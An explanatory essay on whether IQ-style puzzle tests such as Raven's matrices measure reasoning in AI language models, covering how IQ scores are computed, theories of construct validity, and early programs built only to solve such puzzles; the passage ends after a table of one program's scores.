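# Do IQ-style puzzle tests measure reasoning in AI systems?

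## The puzzles in IQ tests and how an IQ score is computed

An IQ test measures how well a person solves certain problems compared with other people. Some of the problems call for vocabulary or general knowledge. Others are puzzles that need almost no schooling, such as a grid of figures with one missing or a row of numbers to continue. Psychologists use these puzzles to measure reasoning, and people who test AI systems have borrowed them for the same purpose. In July 2026, the website Tracking AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 an IQ of 136 on a set of unpublished puzzles, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). Whether such a score shows that the system can reason depends on what solving the puzzles requires and what the number 136 means. It helps to explain both for people first, since psychologists made the tests for them.

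The AI systems discussed here are mostly language models. Developers train a language model on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow requests. Many language models now accept pictures as well as text. A reasoning model is a language model also trained to write out many intermediate steps before it answers.

### The kinds of puzzle

Testers call each question in a test an item. Six kinds of item come up often when people test AI systems:

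- A matrix puzzle is a grid of figures, usually three by three, with one cell empty. Say the top row has one, two and three dots, the middle row has one, two and three stars, and the bottom row has one cross, two crosses and a gap. Three crosses belong in the gap.
- A series item gives the start of a sequence and asks for what comes next. After 2, 5, 11, 23 comes 47, because each number is double the last one plus one. With figures, an arrow that points up, then right, then down should point left.
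- An odd-one-out item shows several things and asks which does not belong. Among a triangle, a square, a pentagon and a circle, it is the circle, which has no corners.
- A verbal analogy asks for a word that completes a comparison: hand is to glove as foot is to sock.
- A letter-string analogy does this with letters. If abc becomes abd, what does ijk become? The usual answer is ijl.
- A grid puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each pair an input and an output, and asks for the output of a new input. If every output in the examples is the mirror image of its input, the solver has to draw the mirror image of the new grid.

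The first four have long been used to test people. Letter-string analogies come from research on how people and programs make analogies. Grid puzzles come from ARC, AI researcher François Chollet's test of tasks the solver has rarely or never seen. *The IQ Test That AI Can't Pass* (2024), a blog post whose title is now out of date, compares ARC's puzzles to a more complex version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, the best-known matrix test.

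Most of these items have more than one defensible answer. Someone could turn ijk into ijd by taking the rule to be "replace the last letter with d", which the example doesn't rule out. The answer key depends on test takers preferring the rule the item's writer had in mind, and people mostly do.

### Raven's Progressive Matrices

John C. Raven and Lionel Penrose developed the matrix test in Britain in 1936, and Raven published it in 1938. Raven was studying the genetic and environmental origins of mental ability, and thought existing tests were cumbersome to give and hard to interpret. His teacher, the psychologist Charles Spearman, argued that one central ability underlies performance on all mental tests, and Raven wanted a simple measure of it. Spearman never defined that ability precisely, but thought it had to do with "the eduction of relations", which means working out how things are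 related.

The standard form has 60 items in five sets of twelve, and the items get harder within each set. A coloured form is for young children and the elderly, and an advanced form with 48 items is for adults and adolescents of above-average ability. Because the items contain no words, the test spread quickly. From 1942 everyone who entered the British armed forces took a 20-minute version.

It is less clear what thinking Raven believed each item required. *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (Carpenter, Just and Shell, 1990) draws on his personal notes, which his son provided. Raven wrote items around six characteristics and ranked their difficulty by intuition and clinical experience, but his notes mostly describe the puzzles rather than the thinking needed to solve them. For later versions, the publishers kept and ordered items by how many people got them wrong, without a theory of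 the thinking involved. The modern test is therefore based partly on Raven's idea of reasoning and partly on which items happened to sort people well. Carpenter and colleagues wanted to know how test takers solve the items.

### One matrix puzzle, step by step

They found that five types of rule cover nearly all the items in the advanced form:

| Rule | What happens along a row | Example |
|---|---|---|
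| Constant in a row | A feature stays the same, but changes from one row to the next | Three vertical lines; in the next row, three horizontal ones |
| Quantitative pairwise progression | A size, position or number goes up or down in steps | One square, two squares, three squares |
| Figure addition or subtraction | The first two cells combine, or one takes away from the other, to give the third | Left half of a shape, right half, whole shape |
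| Distribution of three values | Three values of a feature appear once each | A diamond, a square and a triangle, in any order |
| Distribution of two values | A figure appears in two of the cells and is absent from the third | A cross, a cross, nothing |

The grid below uses the same three rules as the sample puzzle in their paper. Each cell has a shape with a line through it.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
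|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Diamond, dark vertical line | Square, striped vertical line | Triangle, clear vertical line |
| Row 2 | Square, clear horizontal line | Triangle, dark horizontal line | Diamond, striped horizontal line |
| Row 3 | Triangle, striped slanted line | Diamond, clear slanted line | ? |

A solver can start by comparing the first two cells of the top row. Both contain a line, so the lines probably go together. The other shapes are a diamond in one cell and a square in the other, and the third cell has a triangle. Three different shapes in three cells suggest a distribution of three values. The solver then goes along the row again, looking only at the texture of the lines. It is dark, then striped, then clear, which is another distribution of three values. On a third pass, the solver sees that all the lines are vertical, so their direction is constant in the row.

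The middle row follows the same pattern. It has the same three shapes and the same three line textures in a new order, and its lines are all horizontal. The bottom row already has a triangle and a diamond, so the square is missing. It also has striped and clear lines, so the dark one is missing, and the lines in this row slant. The answer is a square with a dark slanted line.

In the real test, the solver picks from eight options. The wrong ones, called distractors, include some that fit only part of the solution. In the sample puzzle, someone who has worked out only the rule for the shapes would still have to choose among three squares, two of which are wrong.

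Carpenter and colleagues recorded a student of about average skill on an item with this structure. The student named the three shapes, then said they had lines through them, then mentioned the shading, then the direction of the lines. Several seconds usually passed between rules, while the student looked back and forth between neighbouring cells. The student took 60 gazes to solve the item, which is one of the easiest in the test.

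Two solvers can reach the same answer by different rules. If a row shows an arrow pointing to twelve o'clock, four o'clock and eight o'clock, one person may see three positions that each occur once, and another may see an arrow that turns 120 degrees at every step. Across the 21 items where students split in this way, those who described a change from cell to cell made errors 31% of the time, compared with 53% for those who described a set of values. The best scorers described changes 3.6 times as often as sets of values, while the worst scorers used the two about equally. Seeing the change may make an item easier, or stronger solvers may just tend to see it.

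### What makes an item hard for people

Items that look alike can differ widely in difficulty. In 1964, A. R. Forbes published results for 2,256 British adults on the main set of the advanced form. Hardly anyone missed the first few items, but error rates on the last few were extremely high, partly because people ran out of time.

To find out why, Carpenter and colleagues gave 34 items to 12 students at Carnegie Mellon University, who talked aloud as they worked while a device tracked their eyes. Another 22 students solved 40 items in silence and explained each answer afterwards. In the first group, the number of errors ranged from 2 to 20. The number of rules in an item, excluding constant ones, accounted for 57% of the variation in error rates between items. Items with one rule had an average error rate of 16%, compared with 59% for items with three or four rules. The type of rule also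 mattered. Students found a lone progression very easy, with error rates of 6% and 9% in the two groups, perhaps because a solver can spot it by comparing just two cells.

More rules make an item harder even when each rule is simple, probably because the solver has more to keep track of. The recordings suggest that people find rules one at a time. In items with two rules, students took about 10 seconds to state the first and another 10 to state the second. In items with three rules, the gap was close to 24 seconds per rule. Meanwhile, the solver has to remember which features the rules found so far explain, which are still unexplained, and what to try next. Carpenter and colleagues call this goal management. It takes place in working memory, the limited capacity to hold information in mind while using it. In about half of the errors on items with several rules, the student never mentioned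 at least one of the relevant features or rules, which fits the idea that people lose track.

They also tested the idea on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle very different from a matrix. The solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The researchers first taught 45 students a strategy for it, so the main difficulty left was keeping track of subgoals. Students who made more errors on this puzzle also tended to make more on Raven's test. The correlation was 0.77, about as high as the correlation between two sittings of Raven's test itself. Among the 34 better scorers, it was still 0.57.

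An item's difficulty depends on how easily solvers can work out which figures belong together, as well as on the number of rules. In one item, every row contains rectangles, curves and straight lines. The solver has to group them by whether they are horizontal or vertical, although the natural first guess is that each kind of figure follows its own rule. On items with misleading cues like this, 74% of the errors came from students who had grouped the figures wrongly or could not group them at all.

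This makes the jump from 16% to 59% harder to interpret. Items with two distribution-of-three rules were no harder than items with one. The error rates in the two groups of students were 29% and 21% with two rules, and 29% and 25% with one. The high error rates are in the categories with three or four rules, all of which include items with confusing groupings. So some of the difficulty that seems to come from the number of rules probably comes from the drawings, but with so few students it is hard to say how much. The Tower of Hanoi result is better evidence for the role of memory because it does not depend on the matrix drawings.

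These students easily named the squares, lines and angles in the figures, so the differences in their scores must have come mainly from steps after perception.

### Fluid reasoning, learned knowledge and the general factor

Psychologists care about these puzzles because of a distinction Raymond Cattell introduced in 1943 between fluid reasoning and crystallized intelligence. Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by working out relations, with little help from prior learning. Crystallized intelligence is the knowledge and skill a person has built up through schooling and experience. Matrices and series are meant to measure fluid reasoning, while vocabulary tests mostly measure crystallized intelligence.

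Cattell's former student John Horn illustrated the difference with a riddle. A hospital has 100 patients. Some of them, an even number, have one leg and wear a shoe on it. Half of the rest are barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who knows algebra can call the number of one-legged patients x and solve an equation. A child who has never learned algebra might notice that the two-legged patients average one shoe each, because half wear two and half wear none. The one-legged patients also wear one each, so there must be 100 shoes. Both get the right answer, but only the child has relied on fluid reasoning, and a tester can't tell from the answer alone which method was used.

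People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Spearman called whatever accounts for this tendency the general factor, or g. Statisticians estimate g from the scores of many people on many tests, so it describes how people differ from each other rather than a part of anyone's mind that a test could inspect directly.

There is strong evidence that matrix test scores are closely related to g in people. In a 1983 study that Carpenter and colleagues rely on, Marshalek, Lohman and Snow gave a variety of tests to 241 high-school students and mapped the tests so that those with closely related scores were near each other. Raven's test was near the centre, along with other complex reasoning tests such as letter series. Simpler tests were towards the edge, in separate verbal, numerical and spatial groups. Scores on a test made entirely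 of shapes can therefore be closely related to scores on tests made entirely of words, as long as both require complex reasoning.

Carpenter and colleagues explain this by the steps that such tests share. For example, the series 1 B 3 D 5 G 7 K continues with 9 P. To find this, the solver must separate the numbers from the letters, compare neighbours, and then see that the numbers go up by two while each jump between letters is one longer than the last. The solver also has to keep one rule in mind while finding the other. A matrix puzzle requires very similar steps, although the series involves almost no visual work. Not every psychologist accepts Spearman's single central ability, and Louis Thurstone preferred to speak of many separate abilities, but Raven's test is at the centre of the map on either view.

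Some psychologists have called Raven's test a pure measure of g. According to Gignac's *Raven's is not a pure measure of general intelligence* (2015), this would require scores to be very strongly related to g, to share nothing extra with a narrower family of tests, such as other tests of fluid reasoning, and to reflect almost nothing peculiar to Raven's test. Gignac describes the earlier evidence as very mixed and rejects the claim of purity. A person can therefore be somewhat better at matrices than at reasoning in general, for instance because they have a knack for the format. A high score is still good evidence of how someone will do on other reasoning tests, but several different tests together give a better estimate of g.

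### From right answers to an IQ

The number of right answers on a test, called the raw score, means little alone. Whether 27 out of 35 is impressive depends on how hard the items are. To interpret raw scores, the publisher gives the test to a large sample of people, called the norm group, and compares later test takers' scores with theirs.

Suppose, to make up an example, that people in the norm group get 22 items right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. (The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around the average.) The first step is to work out how many standard deviations a person is above or below the average, a number called z:

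z = (raw score − average of the norm group) / standard deviation of the norm group

Someone with 27 right answers has a z of 1, and someone with 32 has a z of 2. The second step puts this on the familiar scale:

IQ = 100 + 15z

So 27 right answers give an IQ of 115, and 32 give 130. Publishers often use a slightly different method. They find what share of the norm group scored below a given raw score, then look up the z that matches that share on a bell curve. The two methods give the same IQ when the raw scores follow a bell curve.

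The bell curve also turns any IQ back into a rank:

| IQ | z | Share of people with a lower score | How rare a score at least this high is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 1 person in 2 |
| 115 | 1 | 84.1% | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 97.7% | 1 in 44 |
| 136 | 2.4 | 99.2% | 1 in 120 |
| 145 | 3 | 99.87% | 1 in 740 |

A person with an IQ of 136 has therefore scored higher than about 99.2% of the people whom the norm group represents. The score gives the person's rank among other people and does not measure an amount of anything. It makes no sense to say that someone with an IQ of 140 is twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70, because the scale has no zero point. Equal differences in IQ also don't correspond to equal numbers of people. Going from 100 to 115 means overtaking about 34% of the population, while going from 130 to 145 means overtaking about 2%.

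A person's rank can also change while their answers stay the same. Average scores on matrix tests rose from generation to generation during the twentieth century, as the psychologist James Flynn documented using military test records from many countries. A raw score well above average for one generation could be ordinary for the next, so publishers have to find new norm groups from time to time, and the same 27 right answers may then give a lower IQ.

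Very few people in a norm group score at the top of the scale. In a group of 2,000, about three people should score 145 or more, and probably nobody will reach 151. One or two more correct answers can then raise a test taker's IQ score a lot, with almost no one in the norm group to check the conversion from correct answers to IQ against. The online test of Mensa Norway, a branch of the high-IQ society, has 35 matrix puzzles and a 25-minute limit, and it reports no score above 145 to the people who take it, according to 网易's *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026). Tracking AI, however, extends the scale to 151 for models that get every item right.

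## What must be true for a puzzle score to measure reasoning

Tracking AI gave GPT-5.6 an IQ of 136. A reader could take that to mean at least four things:

- The model got as many items right as a person with an IQ of 136 would.
- The model can reason as well as that person.
- The model would do as well as that person on other tasks, such as planning a trip or checking a contract.
- The model is as intelligent as that person.

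A tester can check the claim about items by counting correct answers, but can check the claim about other tasks only by giving the model those tasks. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "criterion" for something a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy on textbook algebra questions. Reasoning ability is a construct, which means that nobody can observe it directly and testers have to infer it from what they can observe.

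One of these claims can be true while another is false. A model that had memorised the answer key would match the person's score without reasoning. A model that reasons poorly might still fill in tax forms well because it has read thousands of them.

The claim about intelligence is the hardest to pin down, since people disagree about what intelligence is. *Defining Intelligence* says that artificial intelligence isn't a psychological construct, because it doesn't come from human cognitive or emotional processes, and suggests calling it a computational construct instead. That term may be sensible, but a difference in origin doesn't settle whether two things share an ability, since a child and a pocket calculator can both add.

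Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would rather drop intelligence from the evaluation of models and ask how widely a model performs well. Their starting point is an average:

generality of a model = average of its performance on each task, weighted by how often the task comes up

Dhar and colleagues add that two models with the same average can differ a lot, because one may fail only the hardest tasks and the other only trivial ones. So they also look at how success falls as tasks get harder. To show that this approach doesn't require a belief in intelligence, they imagine three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot for all three sports, and it becomes flexible. The second trains a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all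 three sports, which Dhar and colleagues think cannot exist because the sports make conflicting demands.

The example shows that people can value breadth without believing in one underlying ability, though one may still exist. Someone also has to decide which tasks go into the average. In effect, the proposal replaces the claim about intelligence with the claim about other tasks, which is at least easier to test.

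### A narrow and a wide sense of reasoning

In a narrow sense, reasoning means finding a relation that nobody has pointed out and applying it to a new case, as someone does when they work out the rules of a matrix puzzle and use them to fill the empty cell. In a wide sense, it also includes working out what follows from stated facts, planning several steps ahead, weighing evidence and deciding which facts matter, all of which a lawyer does when preparing a difficult case.

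Psychologists usually place reasoning within the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which puts narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and the general factor at the top. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) lists three kinds of task under reasoning: inductive tasks such as continuing a sequence, deductive tasks such as logical syllogisms, and planning tasks that require a search over many steps. Matrices, series and analogies are mostly inductive, so a test made only of these puzzles leaves out a good part of reasoning. Psychologists call this construct underrepresentation.

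So the puzzles could directly measure at most reasoning in the narrow sense. With people, testers can often infer more. Kovacs and Conway (2019) report that fluid reasoning predicts people's other broad abilities better than any of those abilities predicts the rest, and that it is almost impossible to distinguish statistically from g. There is therefore good reason to expect a person who does very well on matrices to argue and plan well too. But this inference depends on which abilities go together in people, and we would need separate evidence to make it about a language model.

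### Validity as a network of predictions

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of a construct, such as reasoning. Psychologists have disagreed for decades about what it requires, so the evidence needed to establish it for a machine depends on which account one accepts.

The term "construct validity" comes from a committee of the American Psychological Association in the early 1950s. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain why testers needed it. An employer who picks workers with a block puzzle doesn't need to know what the puzzle measures, as long as the people who do well on it also do well at the job. But once someone says the puzzle measures an ability, it makes sense to ask whether it measures something else instead.

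They give an invented example in which students' scores on a test have a correlation of 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it could also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat at the news too. If it measures anxiety, the scores should also correlate with how tense the students seem to their friends, how badly they think after painful electric shocks, and how they score on another anxiety scale. In the example they do, with correlations of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.68. If the test measures ambition, the scores should correlate with the students' career aims and social class, but they hardly do. The anxiety interpretation therefore survives, at least for now.

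Cronbach and Meehl call a web of such predictions a nomological network. In their view, a construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, so "reasoning" means whatever is related to memory, schoolwork, other tests and so on in the way the best theory of reasoning describes. Evidence that convinces one person may rightly not convince another who has a different theory in mind. This can happen when one uses "reasoning" in the narrow sense and the other in the wide sense.

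The network can include predictions about training. If coaching improves both a pupil's test score and their schoolwork, the test still measures intellectual ability, but if it improves only the score, the test is a poor measure. Researchers could ask the same question about a model trained on thousands of matrix puzzles. Cronbach and Meehl also recommend watching people solve the items. A psychologist who did this with a US Navy aptitude test found that it drew on both spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning.

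"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" defines a construct as an attribute of people, but nothing in its account rules out machines. Physicists measure the temperature of the sun and the temperature of the air in a room in completely different ways, but they can call both temperature because one theory connects the two measurements. By contrast, people and models can take the same IQ test, but no well-confirmed theory of reasoning covers both.

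### Validity as cause and effect

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They don't think validity depends on the network of theoretical relations between the attribute and other variables.

Correlation alone doesn't meet the second condition. Among children, shoe size correlates with reading skill because both increase with age, but shoe size doesn't measure reading skill. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want researchers to study how the attribute produces the score, rather than what else the score correlates with.

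Suppose one model solves 30 of 35 matrix puzzles and another solves 15. If the better model finds relations that the other misses, the puzzles measure narrow reasoning in these two models. If it merely sees the pictures more clearly, or has trained on more puzzle books, they measure something else, even if it also scores higher on every other test. To decide between these explanations, researchers need to know how each model gets from the puzzle to the answer. Carpenter and colleagues tracked students' eyes to study this. With a model, researchers can read its written working or try to trace its internal computations.

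The condition that the attribute exists may be harder to meet. Models must have something that deserves to be called reasoning, and it must vary from one model to another.

### Intelligence as what the tests test

One way to avoid all this is to define the attribute by the test. The idea goes back to a public argument about the intelligence tests that the US Army used in the First World War. The journalist Walter Lippmann attacked such tests in *The New Republic*, warning in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922) that people easily mistake an intelligence test for something like a foot rule because its results are numbers. The two kinds of measure differ because length is the same quality in a soldier as in a heap of bricks, and people have learned to isolate it in both.

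A year later, in the same magazine, the psychologist Edwin Boring (1923) offered a much more modest definition in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*: "Intelligence is what the tests test." Taken at face value, this would settle the question about machines, because a model that scored 136 would have an intelligence of 136.

Boring himself called the definition narrow and wanted to use it only until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. He supported it with the observations that people who retake a test get roughly the same score and that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. He inferred that each test measures both intelligence and some special ability. He also objected that the mazes and puzzle boxes researchers used on animals could not count as tests of intelligence until correlations had shown that the tests were related. By the same reasoning, anyone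 who wants to use his definition for language models first has to show that the models' scores on matrix puzzles correlate with their scores on other tests.

Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, defend a more lasting version of Boring's definition. They start from the possibility that a child's abilities strengthen each other. A good memory might help a child learn words, and knowing more words might help the child reason. People who are good at one thing would then tend to be good at others, even if no single ability caused this. An IQ score would be an index like the Dow Jones, which sums up share prices but doesn't make the economy grow. The best mix of test items would be the one that best predicts success at school, at work or wherever else people want to predict it.

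On this view, an index for machines is acceptable in principle. But including matrices in it would need a new justification, because the reason to include them so far is that they predict well in people. Language models also don't develop as children do, so their abilities may correlate for other reasons, or correlate less. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that an index of this kind should count as a measurement of intelligence. Borsboom's two papers are consistent on this point, since an index that causes nothing cannot meet the causal condition.

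### Which account suits language models

In March 2026, Freiesleben, a philosopher of science in Munich, compared three accounts of validity as guides for testing language models: the network account, the causal account, and one from the psychologist Samuel Messick. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick treats validity as a judgement about what a score means and how people use it, including the social consequences. For example, a score might be good enough for choosing which model to try first, but not for letting that model decide who gets a disability benefit.

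Freiesleben prefers the network account. The causal account is too demanding, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning inside it, beyond behaving in ways that look like reasoning in people. Researchers who study the insides of models have found parts that deal with Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition, but nothing comparable for an ability as broad as reasoning. Freiesleben thinks it would be too strict to stop attributing such abilities to models, as a defender of the causal account might propose in response, because talking about abilities helps people describe and predict what models do. Messick's account helps testers defend an interpretation of a score, but it gives them little help in working out what reasoning is.

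Freiesleben then describes how to build a test of reasoning for language models:

1. Write down the network first, for instance by starting from CHC. It should state which tasks make up reasoning and how reasoning relates to other abilities.
2. Write a test for each task. The items should represent the task well, and two independent tests of the same task should agree.
3. Combine the results into a reasoning score and compare many models. Models with higher reasoning scores should tend to have better working memory, while their emotional intelligence should be unrelated.
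4. Where the results conflict with the network, revise the tests or the network.

Borsboom objects that theories in psychology are too loose to single out one construct. Freiesleben answers that researchers can give the same model far more tests than any person would sit through, so they can build a richer network.

By this standard, an IQ score from 35 matrix puzzles is very weak evidence for a claim about reasoning. It covers only one of several tasks, and nobody has to compare it with anything else before publishing it. Replacing the online puzzles with a professional test such as the Wechsler scales would not be enough either. Freiesleben points out that the validity of a test depends partly on who takes it, and a model may have trained on the items.

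The last step of the proposal has a weakness. Freiesleben starts from a theory of human abilities so that "reasoning" keeps the meaning people expect. But some of the studies Freiesleben cites suggest that models can be very good at reasoning tests and very bad at working memory, which is unexpected under CHC. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first. If the mismatch persists and researchers change the network, they also change what "reasoning" means, but most readers of the score will still understand the word in the old way.

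Correlations between test scores across models can also mislead. If more data and computing power make a new model better at almost everything, its scores on different tests will rise together even if those tests have nothing to do with reasoning. So even someone who doubts that reasoning is a thing inside the model has good reason to keep asking the causal question of how it found its answers. Cronbach and Meehl also counted studies of how people solve the items among the best evidence about a test.

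### The case for giving human tests to machines

There are still good reasons to use these tests. Psychologists have spent about a century finding out what IQ scores correlate with in people, while most tests for AI systems are only a few years old. The puzzles also require little knowledge. A language model has read far more than any person could, which gives it a huge advantage in an exam on law or medicine. In a matrix puzzle, everything needed to find the rule is supposed to be on the page, so a vast memory should help less. Finally, a company can choose benchmarks on which its own model does well, but an outsider can give the same 35 puzzles to every model and compare the results with people's.

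Doubts about AI test scores may also reflect a double standard. If a person scores 136 on an unpublished test, hardly anyone asks whether the person reasoned. Cronbach and Meehl describe a child with an IQ of 135 whose three teachers complain about how stupid he is. They would trust the score and look for whatever was holding the child back, such as poor study skills. When a model scores 136 and then makes a silly mistake, many people blame the test. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* suggests that AI's abilities may seem uneven, and ours even, only because we have made ourselves the standard. If we stop counting a test as soon as a machine passes it, no result could show that machines reason.

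This is a fair objection to anyone who would reject every possible result. It is weaker against someone who asks for more evidence, because trust in the child's score rests on evidence about children. Psychologists at first valued Alfred Binet's early intelligence tests because the scores tended to agree with what teachers thought of their pupils. They came to trust the test over the teacher only later. Testers also discount a person's score if, for instance, the person has seen the answers beforehand or cannot read the instructions. For people and machines alike, a score can count to the extent that there is evidence it means something for test takers of that kind. A model that passed the relevant checks would then deserve the same credit as a person.

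The philosopher Gökhan Akbay criticizes this century of evidence. He argues that psychologists reasoned in a circle when they defined, measured and explained intelligence, because they relied too much on correlations between test scores and had no benchmark independent of the tests. Cronbach and Meehl thought a science could legitimately start with a rough standard and develop a measure more reliable than that standard. For example, people first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with what felt hot, and later trusted them more than their own skin. But physicists also developed a theory of heat that explained why thermometers work, and Akbay thinks intelligence testing never got a real theory of its own.

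Even if Akbay is right, people who do well on matrices tend to do well on other reasoning tests. But the lack of a theory matters more when the test taker is a machine, because if nobody knows exactly why matrices work so well in people, it is hard to say whether they should work in anything else. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) go further, calling on researchers to stop using human tests for AI altogether.

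### The argument from score to reasoning

Anyone who concludes from a high puzzle score that a model reasons well relies on several assumptions. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. Only reasoning earns a high score on these puzzles.
2. The human scale carries over, so that 136 means the same for a model as for a person.
3. The items are new to the model.
4. The format of the items neither gives answers away nor hides ability.
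5. The model's right answers come from the rules that the items' writers intended.
6. The score predicts how well the model does on other tasks.

Testers take most of these conditions for granted with people, usually with good reason. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell warns in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 conference talk, that human tests often rest on assumptions that fail for AI systems. A model may have seen the test items during training, or may piece an answer together from similar items. It may also pick up on an accidental feature that goes with the right answer.

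Mitchell compares this to Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. In 1904, an official inquiry concluded that Hans's abilities were genuine, partly because he could answer when his trainer was away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst later found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans stopped tapping in response to tiny changes in people's expressions, so his correct answers weren't evidence that he could do arithmetic, even though nobody had cheated.

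A high score can be evidence of reasoning even if there are other ways to solve the puzzles, as long as researchers show that the model didn't use them. Showing this takes several checks, because even a new puzzle can have answer options that give away the answer. A bad format can also make a model seem worse at reasoning than it is, for example if the model could find the rule but can't make out the picture.

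How much of the argument someone needs depends on what they want to claim:

| Claim about a model with an IQ score of 136 | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| It got as many items right as a person with that score | The model and the norm group took comparable tests, and the conversion to IQ is correct |
| It reasons as well as that person | Premises 1 to 5, or other evidence that the model solved the items by reasoning |
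| It would do as well as that person on other tasks | Premises 2 and 6 |
| It is as intelligent as that person | All six premises, and an agreed definition of intelligence |

The claim about other tasks doesn't depend on how the model solves the puzzles. A score, like the employer's block test, can be useful for prediction even if nobody knows what it measures. Someone who claims only that a model can find new relations, without comparing it to a person, doesn't need the human scale.

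If one of the premises is false, the model may still be able to reason, just as a student who copied the answers in an exam may still know the subject. But it would take another test to find out.

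## Programs built to solve the puzzles and nothing else

Researchers have written programs to solve IQ puzzles since the early 1960s, and most of these programs can do nothing else. They are a good test of whether a high score requires reasoning. If such a program scores as well as a person, something much narrower than the person's ability to reason must be enough for that score.

### A program for geometric analogies

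Evans (1964), in *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems*, describes a program called ANALOGY. Its problems ask: figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of five answer figures? Most of them came from tests that the American Council on Education made for students. In one example, the figures look like this:

| Figure | What it shows |
|---|---|
| A | A dot above a triangle, with a small rectangle inside the triangle |
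| B | The rectangle to the left of the triangle |
| C | A dot above a large shape, with a Z inside the shape |
| Answer 1 | The dot, the large shape and the Z, arranged as in C |
| Answer 2 | The Z to the left of the large shape |
| Answer 3 | The Z inside the large shape |
| Answer 4 | The dot above the large shape |
| Answer 5 | The Z alone |

Everyone Evans asked chose answer 2. ANALOGY reaches it as follows:

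1. It reads a description of each figure as a list of coordinates and curves. Evans wrote these descriptions by hand.
2. It splits each figure into separate objects.
3. It works out how the objects are related. To check whether the rectangle is inside the triangle, it draws a line from the rectangle to the edge of the picture and counts how often the line crosses the triangle. An odd number means that the rectangle is inside.
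4. It looks for the same objects in other figures, allowing for rotation, reflection and changes of size. It finds the triangle and the rectangle again in B, but not the dot.
5. It writes a rule that turns A into B: remove the object at the top, and move the inner object from inside the outer one to its left.
6. It rejects answers that lose the wrong number of objects. One object disappears between A and B, so answers 1 and 5 are out.
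7. For each remaining answer, it removes details from the rule until the rule fits both pairs of figures. To fit answer 3, for instance, it has to give up the move to the left.
8. It chooses the answer whose rule keeps the most detail, which is answer 2.

Evans never gave ANALOGY a complete test, but estimated that it would solve 15 to 20 problems out of 30. The median score of college-preparatory students was 17 in ninth grade and 20 in twelfth grade.

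ANALOGY arguably does reason in the narrow sense, since it worked out the rule for this problem from one pair of figures and applied it to another. But Evans had decided beforehand which relations to look for, how to compare two rules, and that the task was to find a rule. Kunda (2020), in *AI visual imagery and a case study*, looks at how a program might learn such things from experience, including what the task is. People who take the test have to understand the task themselves, usually from a short instruction.

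Once someone has made these choices, the remaining work may be easy. *Machine generation of geometric analogy problems* (1978) found that most such problems are rather simple for a computer, because a small set of building blocks can represent many of them. A modest program can therefore be enough to solve a problem that challenges an average student.

### An average IQ from 960 lines of code

ANALOGY solved one kind of puzzle. Forty years later, Pritika Sanghi, an undergraduate at Monash University in Australia, wrote a program that took whole IQ tests. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes the program, which was about 960 lines of Perl code.

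The program uses keywords to identify the type of question. If a question contains "what" and "sequence" followed by a row of digits, it is probably a number series. The program then tries the types of series that IQ tests use most, such as adding a fixed number, multiplying by a fixed number, or adding the previous two terms. Some of the series it can handle are moderately hard for people. One example is 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, where each number from the third on is the sum of the previous two, plus two, so the next number is 32. For word puzzles, the program searches a list of 25,143 words. If asked for two letters that complete "wi" and begin a word ending in "nt", it could find "se", for "wise" and "sent".

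Sanghi and Dowe listed nine common kinds of question, and their program attempted only three: missing numbers, missing letters, and missing beginnings or endings of words. It could not handle matrices, odd-one-out items or anything with pictures. For each question with n options that the program couldn't handle, they gave it 1/n of a point, the average score from random guessing. They also rewrote most of the questions into a form the program could read.

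| Test | Program's IQ | Average range for people, as given by Sanghi and Dowe |
|---|---|---|
| A.C.E. | 108 | 100 |
| Eysenck 1 | 107.5 | 90–110 |
| Eysenck 2 | 107.5 | 90–110 |
| Eysenck 3 | 101 | 90–110 |
| Eysenck 4 | 103.25 | 90–110 |
| Eysenck 5 | 107.5 | 90–110 |
| Eysenck 6 | 95 | 90–110 |
| Eysenck 7 | 112.5 | 90–110 |
| Eysenck 8 | 110 | 90–110 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 | 80–120 |
| Testedich.de | 84 | 100 |
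| Test from Norway | 60 | 100 |
| Average | 96.27 | 92–108 |

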